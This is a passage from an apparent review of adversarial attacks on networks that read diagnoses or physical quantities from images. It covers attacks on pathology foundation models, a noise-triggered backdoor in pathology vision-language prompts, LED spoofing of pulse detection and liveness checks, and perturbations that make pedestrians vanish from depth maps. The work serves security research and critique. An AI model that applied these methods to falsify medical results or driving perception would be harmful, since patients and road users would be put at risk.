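| Stomach, ResNet | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Stomach, ResNet, hardened | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
| Stomach, transformer, hardened | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

An area of 0.000 means the attack completely reversed the ranking, so every patient with one subtype scored below every patient with the other. Averaging gave no protection here because the attack covered all the tiles.

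In a test on 450 kidney tiles, projected gradient descent succeeded 14.44% of the time against both ResNet at a budget of 0.00025 and the transformer at a budget of 0.0015. The transformer therefore withstood about six times the budget, which is a smaller difference than the group claimed when it called transformers "orders of magnitude more robust" and recommended them for medical products.

In the kidney task, adversarial training had a larger effect than the choice of architecture. At the highest attack budget in the table, the adversarially trained ResNet scored 0.932, slightly above the adversarially trained transformer and well above the ordinary transformer. The group cautions that this defence requires knowing the attack in advance.

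Training on random noise helped much less in another experiment. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems* (Li and Liu, 2023) reports a fast gradient sign method attack on a convolutional network that separates benign from malignant breast tissue. The attack reduced the network's accuracy on cancer images from 98.90% to 10.99%. After the network was trained on images with random noise, the attack reduced its accuracy from 96.70% to 27.47%. These percentages fit a test set of 91 images, so noise training raised the number of correct answers under attack from 10 to 25.

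Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues offer several reasons for the transformer's resistance. Its gradients were smaller, which means a lower gain under a linear approximation. Its feature vectors formed tighter, better-separated groups for the different cancers, and attacks distorted these groups less. The researchers also suggest that processing whole squares of the image makes a transformer less dependent on fine lines and edges. Size and extra training data don't seem to explain the result, since a larger convolutional network with more pretraining was about as vulnerable as ResNet.

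The comparison has limited practical meaning because the perturbation budgets are so small. A budget of 0.0015 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 is 0.38 of an 8-bit grey level, so saving an attacked tile as an ordinary 8-bit image would round every pixel back to its original value and erase the attack. The results show how sensitive the networks are to tiny changes in a clean image, but an attacker would have to pass fractional pixel values directly to the network to use such a perturbation.

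The group also tested a budget of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, and all the networks failed. The black-box Square Attack and AutoAttack, which combines several methods, both stopped at success rates of 54.89% for ResNet and 55.78% for the transformer. Those are probably the shares of tiles that each network had classified correctly before the attacks, in which case both attacks caused the networks to misclassify all of those tiles.

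Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues considered an attack budget of 0.1 less relevant because it is near the limit of human perception. However, they put that limit at 0.13 for noise computed on the transformer and 0.19 for noise computed on ResNet, based on one doctor's assessment of three tiles. By their own measure, the attack would have escaped notice. They tested no budgets between 0.0015 and 0.1, the range in which an attack can persist in a saved file and still be hard to see.

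### One pattern for seven encoders

A pathology foundation model is a large encoder that its developers train once, often on huge collections of slides without labels, and that others reuse for many tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, attacked such encoders with a single fixed pattern. Their loss doesn't involve a diagnosis. It compares the feature vectors of the clean and altered tile, $h(x)$ and $h(x+\delta)$, by their cosine similarity:

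$$\frac{h(x)\cdot h(x+\delta)}{\|h(x)\|_2\,\|h(x+\delta)\|_2}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To minimise it, the group used projected gradient descent on one shared pattern, as in the steering experiments, with batches of five training tiles. The pattern is the size of one tile, 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, and may change each value by at most 20 of 255 grey levels, or 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. When computing each step, the group also applied random masking and left out parts of the attention calculation, so that the pattern wouldn't depend on features specific to one encoder.

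The group used 900 tiles of colon tissue, 100 from each of nine classes such as fat, muscle and tumour. Ten passes through the tiles took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. Using 100,000 tiles instead made no clear difference.

To measure the damage, the group trained a simple linear classifier on each encoder's clean feature vectors. It then added the pattern to tiles from a separate set of 7,180 from 50 other patients. The table shows accuracy for three of the seven encoders when the pattern was made using only UNI2-h.

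| Encoder | Clean | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% |

Guessing among nine equally common classes would give 11% accuracy, so the pattern left UNI2-h with almost no useful information. The attack didn't use the weights of the other two encoders, and it also lowered the accuracy of the remaining four. Patterns made on each of the seven encoders transferred to some degree to the other six.

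Random noise with the same limit of 20 grey levels had almost no effect. The optimised pattern's typical change is larger because many of its values are at the limit, but it is less than twice that of the noise. Most of the damage must therefore come from how the changes are arranged.

Wang and colleagues also made perturbations for single tiles and for single tissue classes. For these, they used the correct labels and tried to increase the classifier's error directly.

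| Perturbation | Accuracy on tiles used to make it | Accuracy on new tiles |
|---|---|---|
| One per tile | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| One per tissue class | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| One for everything | 14.10% | 12.27% |

The tailored perturbations worked best on the tiles they were made for. Similarly, removing the masking and attention steps made the pattern more damaging to the encoder used to make it and less damaging to the others. Making the pattern on several encoders in turn spread the damage more evenly but reduced the damage to each one.

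The pattern is less effective on other tissue, lowering accuracy by only about 20% on tiles from six cancers outside the colon dataset. The attack is also untargeted and spreads wrong answers over many classes, so it could sabotage a laboratory but not forge a particular diagnosis.

### What is left of the transformer's advantage

All seven encoders are vision transformers. Their default design cuts each tile into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, and the optimised pattern often contains a visible grid aligned with those squares. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues had noticed a similar alignment in the noise they computed on their transformer. The shared grid may partly explain why the pattern transfers so well, but Wang and colleagues left convolutional networks for future work, so there is no comparison to test this.

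Their result is consistent with the measurements from 2022, because the budget of 0.078 is 52 times the highest one at which the earlier transformer withstood attack and close to the 0.1 at which it failed. But the result undermines the recommendation that medical products should rely on transformers for "inherent protection", since it shows that a transformer can lose nearly all its accuracy to a pattern that is hard to see and strong enough to store in an ordinary file.

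A larger benchmark, *THUNDER* (Marza, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025), also found heavy damage at a much smaller budget. It used projected gradient descent to attack 23 encoders on 12 sets of labelled tiles, and measured performance with the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and reaches 100 for a perfect classifier. At a budget of 0.0015, the 11 pathology encoders trained on images alone lost between 33.6 and 58.0 points on average. H-Optimus-1, one of the best on clean tiles with a score of 83.3, lost the most.

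The 2022 comparison also used an attack strength of 0.0015, but its transformer's area under the curve fell only from 0.958 to 0.827. The two tests aren't equivalent, though. Marza and colleagues scored labels for single tiles and attacked frozen encoders with a linear classifier on top, while Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ranked patients by the average of 100 tiles and had trained the whole network for the task. The pixel scales may also differ. Still, the spread of 24 points among 11 broadly similar encoders suggests that knowing a model is a transformer doesn't help much in predicting its robustness.

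### One encoder behind many products

Encoders are expensive to train and slow to run. Marza and colleagues estimate that Virchow2 needs about 514 hours on a graphics card to process roughly 4,000 slides, or about 8 minutes per slide. It therefore makes sense for a laboratory to download an existing encoder, compute the feature vectors once, and reuse them for later tasks. If a slide contains a harmful pattern when its vectors are computed, the damaged vectors will affect every task that reuses them.

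Sharing encoders also makes attacks easier. Wang and colleagues downloaded their seven encoders from a public website. Anyone can do the same and use an encoder's weights to compute a pattern, without knowing anything about the small network a company has added on top. Wang and colleagues argue that even proprietary systems are therefore at risk. That is plausible, but they didn't attack a commercial product, and a company may have retrained its copy of the encoder. Marza and colleagues found that the feature spaces of different encoders tend to grow less alike when researchers adapt them to a task, so attacks might transfer less well.

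The seven encoders also aren't seven independent tests, because three come from the company Bioptimus and two from Paige, and models from one developer may share data or methods. The transfers from UNI2-h to Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath are stronger evidence because those three encoders come from different organisations.

Wang and colleagues expect the damage to reach the slide's final score, but they measured only tile labels. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) offers some indirect support. It tests how well slide-level predictions withstand ordinary differences between hospitals, using six frozen encoders and two methods of combining tiles. With one method, the average robustness score was 85.0 for the encoder CONCH and 67.3 for Kaiko; with the other, it was 81.4 and 65.3. Changing the encoder mattered far more than changing the combining method, so the network that combines the tiles evidently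 doesn't compensate for a weak encoder. An optimised pattern might behave differently from these hospital differences.

Repairing a shared encoder could also benefit every task built on it, although users would have to recompute their stored feature vectors. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes retraining ten encoders to depend less on staining and scanners, and Wang and colleagues propose using their patterns for adversarial training.

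### Models that match images to words

A pathology vision-language model has one encoder for images and another for text. To classify a tile, it compares the tile with captions such as "an image of adipose tissue" and chooses the closest. In *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?*, Al Majzoub, Malik and colleagues (2025) used the fast gradient sign method to attack seven vision-language models, most of them built for pathology or medicine. A perturbation budget of 0.01 hardly affected them. Accuracy fell by up to 14% at a budget of 0.1 and by up to 20% at 0.3, which allows changes of 76 grey levels.

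These models are probably less robust than this result suggests, because the attack takes only one step. In the steering experiments, one step caused a small fraction of the error that many steps caused. Marza and colleagues used many steps with a smaller perturbation budget and found that the attack degraded vision-language models more than pathology encoders trained on images alone. They classified the image features directly instead of comparing them with captions, which may explain part of the difference.

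Small changes to the text did more harm. On a set of colon tiles, swapping letters in the captions lowered CONCH's balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) from 61% to 28%. Even with correct captions, it ranged from 40% to 67% across ten reasonable wordings. None of these tests used an optimised attack.

Thota, Veerla and colleagues demonstrated an attack on a pathology vision-language model in 2024, which Marza and colleagues cite. A search for similar attacks from 2026 found related work, but no study that clearly shows an optimised change to a tissue image misleading a finished model. *PathGLS* (2026) tests whether a model's written report changes when the stain colours change or the prompt includes a false clinical history. *When Background Matters* (2026) presents a transferable attack on medical vision-language models, with examples from skin photographs and radiology.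 In *BAPLe* (2024) and its successor *BAPLe++* (2026), the attacker plants a backdoor while tuning the text prompt, and an almost invisible noise pattern triggers it later. The encoders stay unchanged, so checking their weights would not reveal the backdoor.

### Labels, scores and gene activity

None of these researchers reported an error in a continuous measurement. Foote and colleagues, Li and Liu, Marza and colleagues, and Al Majzoub and colleagues all reported label attacks. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues came closest, because their area under the curve depends on each patient's average score, but it measures only how the patients rank, not how far any score moved. Wang and colleagues also showed damage to the feature vectors, which makes theirs an intermediate attack for any program that computes a number from those vectors.

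These tests have included biomarker prediction only as a classification task. In one of the seven tasks that Al Majzoub and colleagues used, the models had only to decide whether a tumour had microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. A short search of one preprint server found no attack on software that predicts gene activity from tissue images.

Under attack, UNI2-h's feature vectors collapsed into a tight cluster, so a program that calculates a continuous risk score from such vectors would probably return similar numbers for very different tumours. A laboratory might notice this if it affected a whole day's patients, but not if it affected only one. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues point out that a forecast of treatment response would be a particularly dangerous target, because a pathologist can't check it against the slide and the error would show only later.

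### Saving, normalising and rescanning

Foote and colleagues mention compression and rescanning as ordinary sources of variation, but none of the attack studies here reports whether either removes a perturbation. Rounding to whole grey levels would erase perturbations within the small budgets of 2022, as shown above, but not a pattern of 20 levels. JPEG compression, which many scanners use, mainly discards fine detail, so it might weaken the pattern, but the size of the effect would have to be measured.

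Wang and colleagues attacked colon tiles that had already been stain-normalised. In a hospital, an attacker who edited the stored slide would do so before the software normalised its colours. Normalisation applies the same colour conversion across a tile, so it would probably rescale the adversarial pattern rather than average it away. It could also go wrong if the pattern distorted the estimate of the dye colours. Al Majzoub and colleagues found that even on clean tiles, leaving out normalisation lowered the models' performance by between 2% and 12%.

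An attacker who edits the slide would also have to predict where the software will cut it into tiles. Wang and colleagues always aligned their pattern with the encoder's input. If the software started cutting a few pixels further along, the pattern would be misaligned and might lose some of its effect.

The simplest remedy is to rescan the glass slide. The perturbation exists only in the image file, so a new scan is clean unless the attacker also controls the scanner. A laboratory that keeps its slides can therefore check a suspicious result by rescanning the slide on another machine, allowing for the usual variation between scans.

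## Attacks on physical quantities read directly from images

Some networks estimate a physical quantity directly from pixels, without producing an outline or map that a person could compare with the image. A pathologist who doubts a slide's score can look at the tissue again, but nobody can see a pulse in a video of a face or the average density of the universe in a map of matter, so a wrong estimate may look as believable as a correct one.

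### A pulse from a video of a face

Remote photoplethysmography estimates a person's pulse from ordinary video. Haemoglobin in the blood absorbs some of the light falling on the skin, so the skin changes colour slightly with every heartbeat. Zhou, Paruchuri and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations*, put the change at typically less than 1% of the intensity. For skin with a brightness of 150 on a scale of 0 to 255, that is less than 1.5 levels. Software can still detect the change by averaging many pixels. Averaging over 64 by 64 pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of 64 but preserves a colour change that all the pixels share.

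Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021), in *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, attacked RPNet, a network that takes clips of 135 frames and outputs one value per frame. Together, these values trace the pulse wave. Other software then finds the strongest frequency in each 30 seconds of the wave and reports it as the heart rate in beats per minute (bpm).

The attack was white-box and targeted. The group chose a sine wave with the desired rate and took 50 signed gradient steps to bring the network's output closer to it. Each step kept some momentum from earlier ones, which helps the search avoid getting stuck. No colour value could change by more than one grey level, a budget of 0.004.

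The test videos showed 11 people, and the 12 target heart rates ranged from 20 to 240 bpm. To get closer to what a lamp could do, the group required the attack to change every pixel in a frame by the same amount, and in some versions allowed it only to add light. In the "prepared" versions, the attacker didn't know the person's pulse and used a fixed colour cycle that the group had derived from perturbations of other videos.

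| Attack on RPNet | Error from true rate | Error from target | Time closer to target than to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.09 bpm | – | – |
| Every pixel separately | 67.80 bpm | 0.00 bpm | 99.9% |
| Whole frame | 67.80 bpm | 0.00 bpm | 99.9% |
| Whole frame, adding light only | 67.80 bpm | 0.00 bpm | 99.9% |
| Whole frame, prepared | 72.80 bpm | 5.00 bpm | 99.9% |
| Whole frame, prepared, adding light only | 62.96 bpm | 5.06 bpm | 92.9% |

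This is a very precise number attack, but the error of 67.80 bpm mostly reflects the choice of targets. When the reading matches the target, its error is the distance between the target and the real pulse, and for someone with a pulse of 90 bpm the 12 targets are 67 bpm away on average. The error from the target is a better measure of the attacker's control. An error of 0.00 from the target still may not mean an exact match, because a 30-second window separates rates only in steps of 2 bpm unless the software interpolates.

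Speth and colleagues compare the 63 bpm error in the last row with a clean error of 0.06 bpm. That clean figure comes from a different set of videos, in which people hardly moved. On the videos used for this attack, the clean error was 2.09 bpm.

A change of one grey level is about as large as the pulse signal in the video, though it would be tiny in a photograph. The attacker can therefore add a false pulse as strong as the real one, so the result doesn't require the network to have an unusually high gain. Changing all the pixels in a frame together did not weaken the attack, which suggests that the network relies mainly on the average colour. Random noise of one level per pixel would shrink to about 1/64 of a level in that average, but the group reports no such control. The group expects a person inspecting the video to miss the change, which is plausible because people can't see the real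 pulse either, but it didn't test this on viewers.

### A light under the chin

For the physical attack, the group placed a colour LED just below a person's chin, out of the camera's view. A small computer ran the LED through the prepared colour cycle. Four people each sat for five two-minute videos, one without the attack and four with target heart rates of 40, 120, 200 and 300 bpm.

The group also tried the light on two older methods, CHROM and POS, which combine the red, green and blue signals with fixed formulas. In a separate test, it replaced the person with a 3D-printed face, which has no pulse. Some face-recognition systems check for a pulse to confirm that a face belongs to a living person.

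| Method | Person, no attack: error from true rate | Person, LED: error from true rate | Person, LED: error from target | Printed face, LED: error from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPNet | 0.06 bpm | 26.90 bpm | 84.22 bpm | 0.44 bpm |
| CHROM | 0.16 bpm | 2.69 bpm | 108.55 bpm | 46.08 bpm |
| POS | 0.07 bpm | 102.82 bpm | 8.26 bpm | 0.43 bpm |

On living people, RPNet's reading was closer to the target than to the truth only 29.8% of the time. The attacks at 40 and 300 bpm failed, so the other two must have worked about 60% of the time on average. The LED's distance also affected the result. In a test at 180 bpm, the researchers moved the LED closer every 30 seconds, and the reading jumped to the target only after a minute.

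POS followed the light almost everywhere, even to 300 bpm, which a monitor could reject as implausible. The 300 bpm target accounts for much of the average error because, for a pulse of 80 bpm, the four targets are 40, 40, 120 and 220 bpm away.

CHROM did best, partly because it filters out frequencies below 42 and above 240 bpm, which excludes two of the four targets. Without the filter, its error rose to 86.26 bpm. So a fixed formula can be more or less vulnerable than a network, and the difference may depend on one processing step.

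The printed face was easier to attack because it had no real pulse to interfere with the false one. RPNet's reading was always within 2 bpm of the target. CHROM's was within 2 bpm 75% of the time, and its error figures fit three accurate readings and one that was wrong by about 184 bpm, probably a reading of 300 bpm. The false wave was noticeably weaker than a living person's, which could help a detector. The attack targeted only the pulse estimate, so it is unknown whether a complete face-recognition system would have accepted the printed face.

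Others have since added false pulses to videos for different reasons. *Hiding Your Signals* (2022) adds a sine signal to the face to stop thieves from copying a person's pulse, which some security systems use to identify people. *FactorizePhys* (2024) warns against using pulse detection to expose deepfakes, because their makers could add a false pulse.

Zhou and colleagues change the pulse that can be read from videos of people's faces, to protect their privacy. Their network compresses the video, combines it with a text such as "Heart rate 90 bpm", and rebuilds the face with that pulse. When the target was 120 bpm, the readings of seven heart-rate estimators were on average 10 to 15 bpm from it, compared with 37 to 57 bpm before editing. They trained the network using only one of these estimators, POS, so the effect transferred to the other six, four of which are neural networks.

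The edit is cruder than the 2021 attack. It changes a typical pixel by about 3 grey levels, partly because of compression, and misses the target by a wider margin. The error figures also need some caution, because the table lists an error of 9.22 bpm for a 60 bpm target as 8.20%, when it is 15% of the target.

A search of one preprint server found no newer gradient-based attack on a network that estimates pulse. Ordinary lighting can cause errors even without an attack. *Reliability-Aware Weighted Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Maps for Heart Rate Monitoring* (Bairagi, Dev and colleagues, 2026) describes the signal as extremely susceptible to changing light, movement, shadows and reflections. *Remote Photoplethysmography in Real-World and Extreme Lighting Scenarios* (2025) reports that learned methods rarely perform well in settings such as a moving car. The LED creates a lighting disturbance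 with the rhythm of a heartbeat.

### Cosmological parameters from a map of matter

Matter in the universe forms clumps, threads and empty regions, and their pattern depends on a few numbers. Two of them are $\Omega_m$, the average density of matter relative to a critical value, and $\sigma_8$, which describes how strongly the density varies from place to place. Astronomers usually estimate them from summaries of the map, above all the power spectrum. To compute it, they split the map into waves of different lengths and average the squared strength of all waves of similar length:

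$$P(k) = \langle |\rho_k|^2 \rangle$$

Here $\rho_k$ is a complex number that gives the strength and position of one wave, and $k$ is larger for shorter waves. Taking the squared magnitude removes the positions, so two maps with very different shapes can have the same power spectrum.

On large scales, the power spectrum loses almost no information. *PatchNet* (2025) explains that the early universe had small, nearly Gaussian density variations, which the power spectrum describes completely. On smaller scales, gravity has since pulled matter into filaments and clumps, and the power spectrum misses part of the information in these shapes, which a network trained on simulated maps can use. *Cosmological parameter estimation from large-scale structure deep learning* (2019) takes this approach and tests its network on smoothed, masked and randomly noisy maps. Checking what such a network has used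 is hard because researchers have found the outputs of its intermediate layers difficult to interpret, as *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing* (2020) notes.

Horowitz and Melchior (2022), in *Plausible Adversarial Attacks on Direct Parameter Inference Models in Astrophysics*, went beyond random noise. They ran 10,000 coarse simulations of a cube roughly 600 million light-years wide, with $\Omega_m$ between 0.05 and 0.55 and $\sigma_8$ between 0.5 and about 1. They flattened each cube into a map and trained a network to give a best estimate and an error bar for each parameter.

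The white-box attack took ten signed gradient steps of 0.01, so no pixel value could change by more than 0.1. The paper doesn't relate this limit to the typical values in a map, which makes it hard to compare with limits used for ordinary images. The attack shifted the estimates by about two standard deviations but changed the power spectrum by less than 0.1%, far less than the natural variation between simulated universes with the same parameters.

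This is a number attack, though Horowitz and Melchior report the shifts relative to the network's error bars instead of as changes in $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$. Two standard deviations seems to describe the stronger examples. Across all the test maps, they report an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, of 1.05. For two bell curves of equal width with centres $d$ standard deviations apart, the divergence is $d^2/2$, so the average corresponds to a combined shift of about 1.4 standard deviations in the two parameters.

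Such a shift matters more when many maps are averaged, because averaging reduces random noise but not a bias that is the same every time, as in the earlier example of a trial with 100 patients. A shift of 1.4 standard deviations may look harmless in one map, but over 100 independent maps it would become 14 standard errors and look like a discovery.

The comparison with the power spectrum is less impressive than it first appears. If the attack adds a wave $n_k$ to each $\rho_k$, the new power is

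$$\langle|\rho_k + n_k|^2\rangle = \langle|\rho_k|^2\rangle + 2\,\mathrm{Re}\langle\rho_k^* n_k\rangle + \langle|n_k|^2\rangle$$

If the added waves are unrelated to the originals, the middle term averages out to zero, so added waves with 3% of the originals' amplitude raise the power by only 0.09%. But an attacker trying to change the power spectrum would line up the added waves with the originals, and the same 3% would raise the power by about 6%. Horowitz and Melchior acknowledge that they didn't look for patterns that affect the power spectrum but not the network. Their comparison, like the MRI study by Antun and colleagues, therefore can't show which method does worse in the worst case.

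### An error that a telescope could make

Nobody is likely to forge a map of the universe. The attack is interesting to astronomers as a stand-in for a systematic error, a flaw in the instrument or the theory that distorts all the data in the same way. Horowitz and Melchior therefore also tried a much simpler change, which depends only on the density $x$ at each point:

$$x_{\text{sys}} = x + \frac{\beta}{1 + e^{ax+b}}$$

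They suggest that a badly calibrated detector or an unexpected effect of gas in galaxy clusters could act like this. They set $a = 0.25$ and $b = -15$ by hand to disturb the network with little visible change, and chose $\beta = 3$ to match the white-box attack's average squared size.

Under the realistic errors, the average divergence from the clean estimates was 0.98, almost as large as under the optimised attack. The divergence between the estimates under the errors and those under the attack was only 0.67, so Horowitz and Melchior conclude that the realistic errors are closer to adversarial attacks than to clean data. This comparison covers only the network's estimates and doesn't show that the altered maps look alike. Two shifts of this size in unrelated directions would give a divergence of about 2, so the errors and the attack probably push the estimates in similar directions.

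The printed formula adds nearly 3 units wherever the density is well below 60 and almost nothing in denser places. This doesn't fit an average squared change similar to that of an attack limited to 0.1 per pixel, unless the two use different units. If the exponent had the opposite sign, only the densest spots would change, which fits better. The sign matters because adding the same amount almost everywhere would trivially leave the power spectrum nearly unchanged, since a constant has no spatial variation.

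A search of one preprint server found no newer attack on a network that estimates cosmological parameters. Related work covers scientific inference in general. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) reports that Gloeckler and colleagues studied in 2023 how to protect estimators used for such inference from adversarial attacks, with some loss of accuracy. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more ordinary problem that real observations differ from the training simulations.

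The 2022 result also applies to only one way of using whole maps. *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs* (2026) points out that the term "field-level inference" covers different methods. Some train a network on simulations, as Horowitz and Melchior did. Others write down an explicit model of how the universe produced the data and search for the parameters that fit. Those methods would need a separate attack.

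### One pixel and the shape of a galaxy

Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAdversaries*, tested a label attack on networks that sort simulated galaxies into spiral, elliptical and merging ones. The images are 100 by 100 pixels in three colour filters, and imitate what a large survey telescope would record after one year or ten years of observation. The larger network, a ResNet18, was trained on ten-year images and correctly classified 72% of new ten-year images, but only 43% of the noisier one-year images.

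The group then changed a single pixel per image, using the same kind of evolutionary search as in the attack on mitosis detection. It describes these attacks as a proxy for cosmic rays, dead camera pixels and compression errors. The network misclassified 136 of the 150 attacked images both with ordinary training and with domain adaptation, which trains it to treat clear and noisy images alike.

Domain adaptation raised the accuracy to 82% on clear images and 66% on noisy ones. It didn't stop the one-pixel attack, although the search needed more rounds. The altered images had to move 2.3 times as far in the network's feature space before their class changed, which the group takes as a sign of robustness. But the distance between clear and noisy versions of the same galaxy also grew, by a factor of about 1.5, so part of the increase may come from the training stretching the whole space.

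The one-pixel result is weak evidence of how often a cosmic ray would cause a wrong label, because a cosmic ray hits a pixel at random, while the search looks for the most harmful change. If only one pixel in each image could change the class, the search might succeed every time, but a random hit would change it only once in 10,000 images. The group could have measured this rate by changing random pixels by realistic amounts.

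The labels come from two measurements, which describe how unevenly a galaxy's light is distributed and how far its brightest parts lie from the centre. Ćiprijanović and colleagues didn't calculate how much the changed pixel would alter these measurements, which may have stayed almost the same.

### Does physical plausibility make better evidence?

Plausible perturbations are worth studying because they can arise without an attacker, for example when a detector is miscalibrated. A pattern that sets thousands of pixels separately is very unlikely to arise by accident, so a scientist who trusts everyone with access to the data can ignore it. The formula used by Horowitz and Melchior also has only three adjustable numbers, so a harmful setting among them is more worrying than one among all possible pixel patterns.

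However, they tuned those numbers against the network. They showed that a harmful error of this shape exists, but not that any real detector produces it, let alone at this size. A stronger test would draw many errors at random from a realistic range and report how many shift the parameters by more than one standard deviation.

Particle physicists have put tighter limits on what counts as a plausible change to the data. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that classify simulated particle collisions. The attacks targeted the predicted labels, and the inputs were lists of measurements rather than images. Each measurement could change by at most three times its uncertainty. An earlier method, *MiniFool* (2025), also took the uncertainties into account, but Flek and colleagues object that it could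 shift a quantity in the same direction in every collision, which would show up in a simple histogram. They therefore penalised changes that had a preferred direction or visibly altered the histograms. A second network trained to tell altered collisions from the originals did no better than guessing.

Under these limits, the attacks reversed only 2% to 3% of decisions. In one task, the network used 12 measurements to recognise collisions that produced top quarks. The attack lowered the share it found from 60.0% to 58.0%. A simple rule with fixed cut-offs found 39.4% with or without the attack, so it was more stable but much less useful than the attacked network.

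The restrictions probably explain only part of the contrast with attacks that fool nearly every image. Under the square-root rule, optimised changes to 12 equally important inputs do about 3.5 times as much harm as random ones, compared with 256 times for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. The attack is also less natural than it looks. Each change is within the measurement error, but the optimiser chooses it to push that collision towards the wrong class, whereas real errors would not be expected to follow the network's gradient.

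The LED attack is stronger evidence in one respect, because the group carried it out with real light and real people, which demonstrates a workable threat to a heart-rate monitor. But the LED actually changes the colour of the skin in the rhythm of a pulse, so the experiment reveals less about any peculiar sensitivity of the network. An arbitrary pixel pattern that adds no false pulse to the average colour would be a better test of that sensitivity, even if nobody could project it onto a face.

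Astronomers already test their analyses against plausible errors without using an optimiser. *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results* (2025) describes a deep-learning analysis of maps of galaxies and of how gravity distorts their light. Its developers added known systematic errors to simulated observations and measured how much the estimated parameters changed. The effect of ordinary gas and stars on the matter distribution was negligible once they excluded the smallest scales. Such tests protect the analysis from the errors they include, and Horowitz and Melchior recommend adversarial examples for finding errors nobody has thought to include.

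## Attacks on depth and motion maps

A depth map gives the distance from the camera to whatever appears at each pixel, usually in metres. An optical flow map gives the apparent motion of each pixel between two video frames. Unlike a heart rate, which is a single number, these maps can contain more than 100,000 numbers, so an attacker can change the whole map or only part of it, such as the distance to one car.

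Two cameras side by side can measure depth by geometry. An object appears at slightly different positions in their images, and this shift, called the disparity, is larger for nearby objects. If the cameras are a distance $b$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, a disparity of $d$ pixels means a depth of

$$Z = \frac{f\,b}{d}$$

A monocular depth network works from a single image, which has no disparity, so it has to rely on cues such as the outlines of objects and the places where they touch the ground. Some of these networks learn from stereo pairs with a known baseline $b$, which lets them later give distances in metres from one image.

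A common score for depth maps is the absolute relative error, the average of $|Z - Z^*|/Z^*$ over all pixels, where $Z^*$ is the reference depth. A reading of 11 m for an object at 10 m is an error of 10%.

### Moving a scene 10% nearer

Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, attacked Monodepth2, a network trained on stereo pairs from a moving car. They multiplied its clean depth map by 0.9 to get a target $Z^t$ in which everything is 10% nearer. Then they looked for a perturbation $v$ that minimised

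$$\frac{\|f(x+v) - Z^t\|_1}{Z^t}$$

The search resembles projected gradient descent, but its 500 steps follow the gradient itself instead of its sign. The budgets ranged from 0.002 to 0.02, or about 0.5 to 5 grey levels. The table gives the average error from the target for several goals on street scenes.

| Goal | Budget | Error from target |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scene 5% nearer or farther | 0.002 | about 1% |
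| Whole scene 10% nearer or farther | 0.002 | about 3% |
| Either of these | 0.02 | below about 0.5% |
| Whole scene up to 30% nearer or farther | 0.02 | about 1% |
| Scene upside down | 0.02 | about 15% |

These errors should be compared with those of the unaltered map, which is already close to some of the targets. If the target is 10% nearer, the unaltered map has an error of 11% (10 m instead of 9 m). An error of 3% therefore means that changes of half a grey level achieved most of the intended shift. With the largest allowed image changes, a car that the network had placed at 20 m would appear at 18 m, give or take about 10 cm.

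This is a number attack with precise control, although the target is based on the network's reading of the clean image, not the true distance. The change is also hard to see. Wong and colleagues showed 28 people 40 pairs of images, 20 of which included an image altered with the largest perturbation budget. On average, people spotted one of the 20 altered images.

The network's response looks fairly linear. The perturbations for "10% nearer" and "10% farther" nearly cancelled when added together, leaving the depth map almost normal. Applying a perturbation that mirrors the scene at a quarter or half strength produced a map partway between the original and its mirror image.

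### One class or one object

Changing only part of the scene is harder. For a 10% shift limited to vehicles or vegetation, the error was about 1%, but for people and traffic signs it was about 6%. If the 6% was measured only over the people, the attack achieved less than half the intended shift. If it was measured over the whole picture, most of the error must come from unwanted changes elsewhere, because people fill only a small part of a street scene. Wong and colleagues suspect that the network uses the whole image to judge each distance, so that changing one object also affects its surroundings.

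To make a target map without a given object, the group deleted the object's depths and filled the hole by interpolating from the depths around its edge. The attack then made cyclists and pedestrians vanish, leaving what looked like a clear road. When the group allowed changes only to the object's pixels, some objects disappeared completely and others only around their edges. Changing only the pixels outside the object could still remove parts of it. The group shows these removals as examples and doesn't report how often they succeed.

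The attempts to turn the street upside down probably failed because Monodepth2 had learned that roads are low in the picture and close to the camera. When the group gave it an ordinary picture upside down, it still put near things at the bottom, where the sky now was. The depth maps of VNL, an indoor network trained on more varied scenes, were easier to turn upside down than to mirror, though the group tested only 20 images.

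The perturbations did not transfer between Monodepth2 and PackNet, which has a different architecture. Transfer between Monodepth2 and its predecessor Monodepth was weak and weakened further as the allowed perturbation size grew, perhaps because larger perturbations fit one network more closely. But a perturbation optimised on both networks at once fooled each as effectively as one made for that network alone. The group concluded that "we are safe for now" because the attacks did not transfer and took about 12 seconds per frame to compute.

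### Depth attacks since then

An attacker who prepares a physical object in advance needs no real-time computation. *SAAM* (2023) reports a depth error of 60% from a natural-looking patch. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) cites printed patches on vehicles that caused mean errors above 6 m in real driving video, and full-body vehicle textures that caused errors beyond 10 m.

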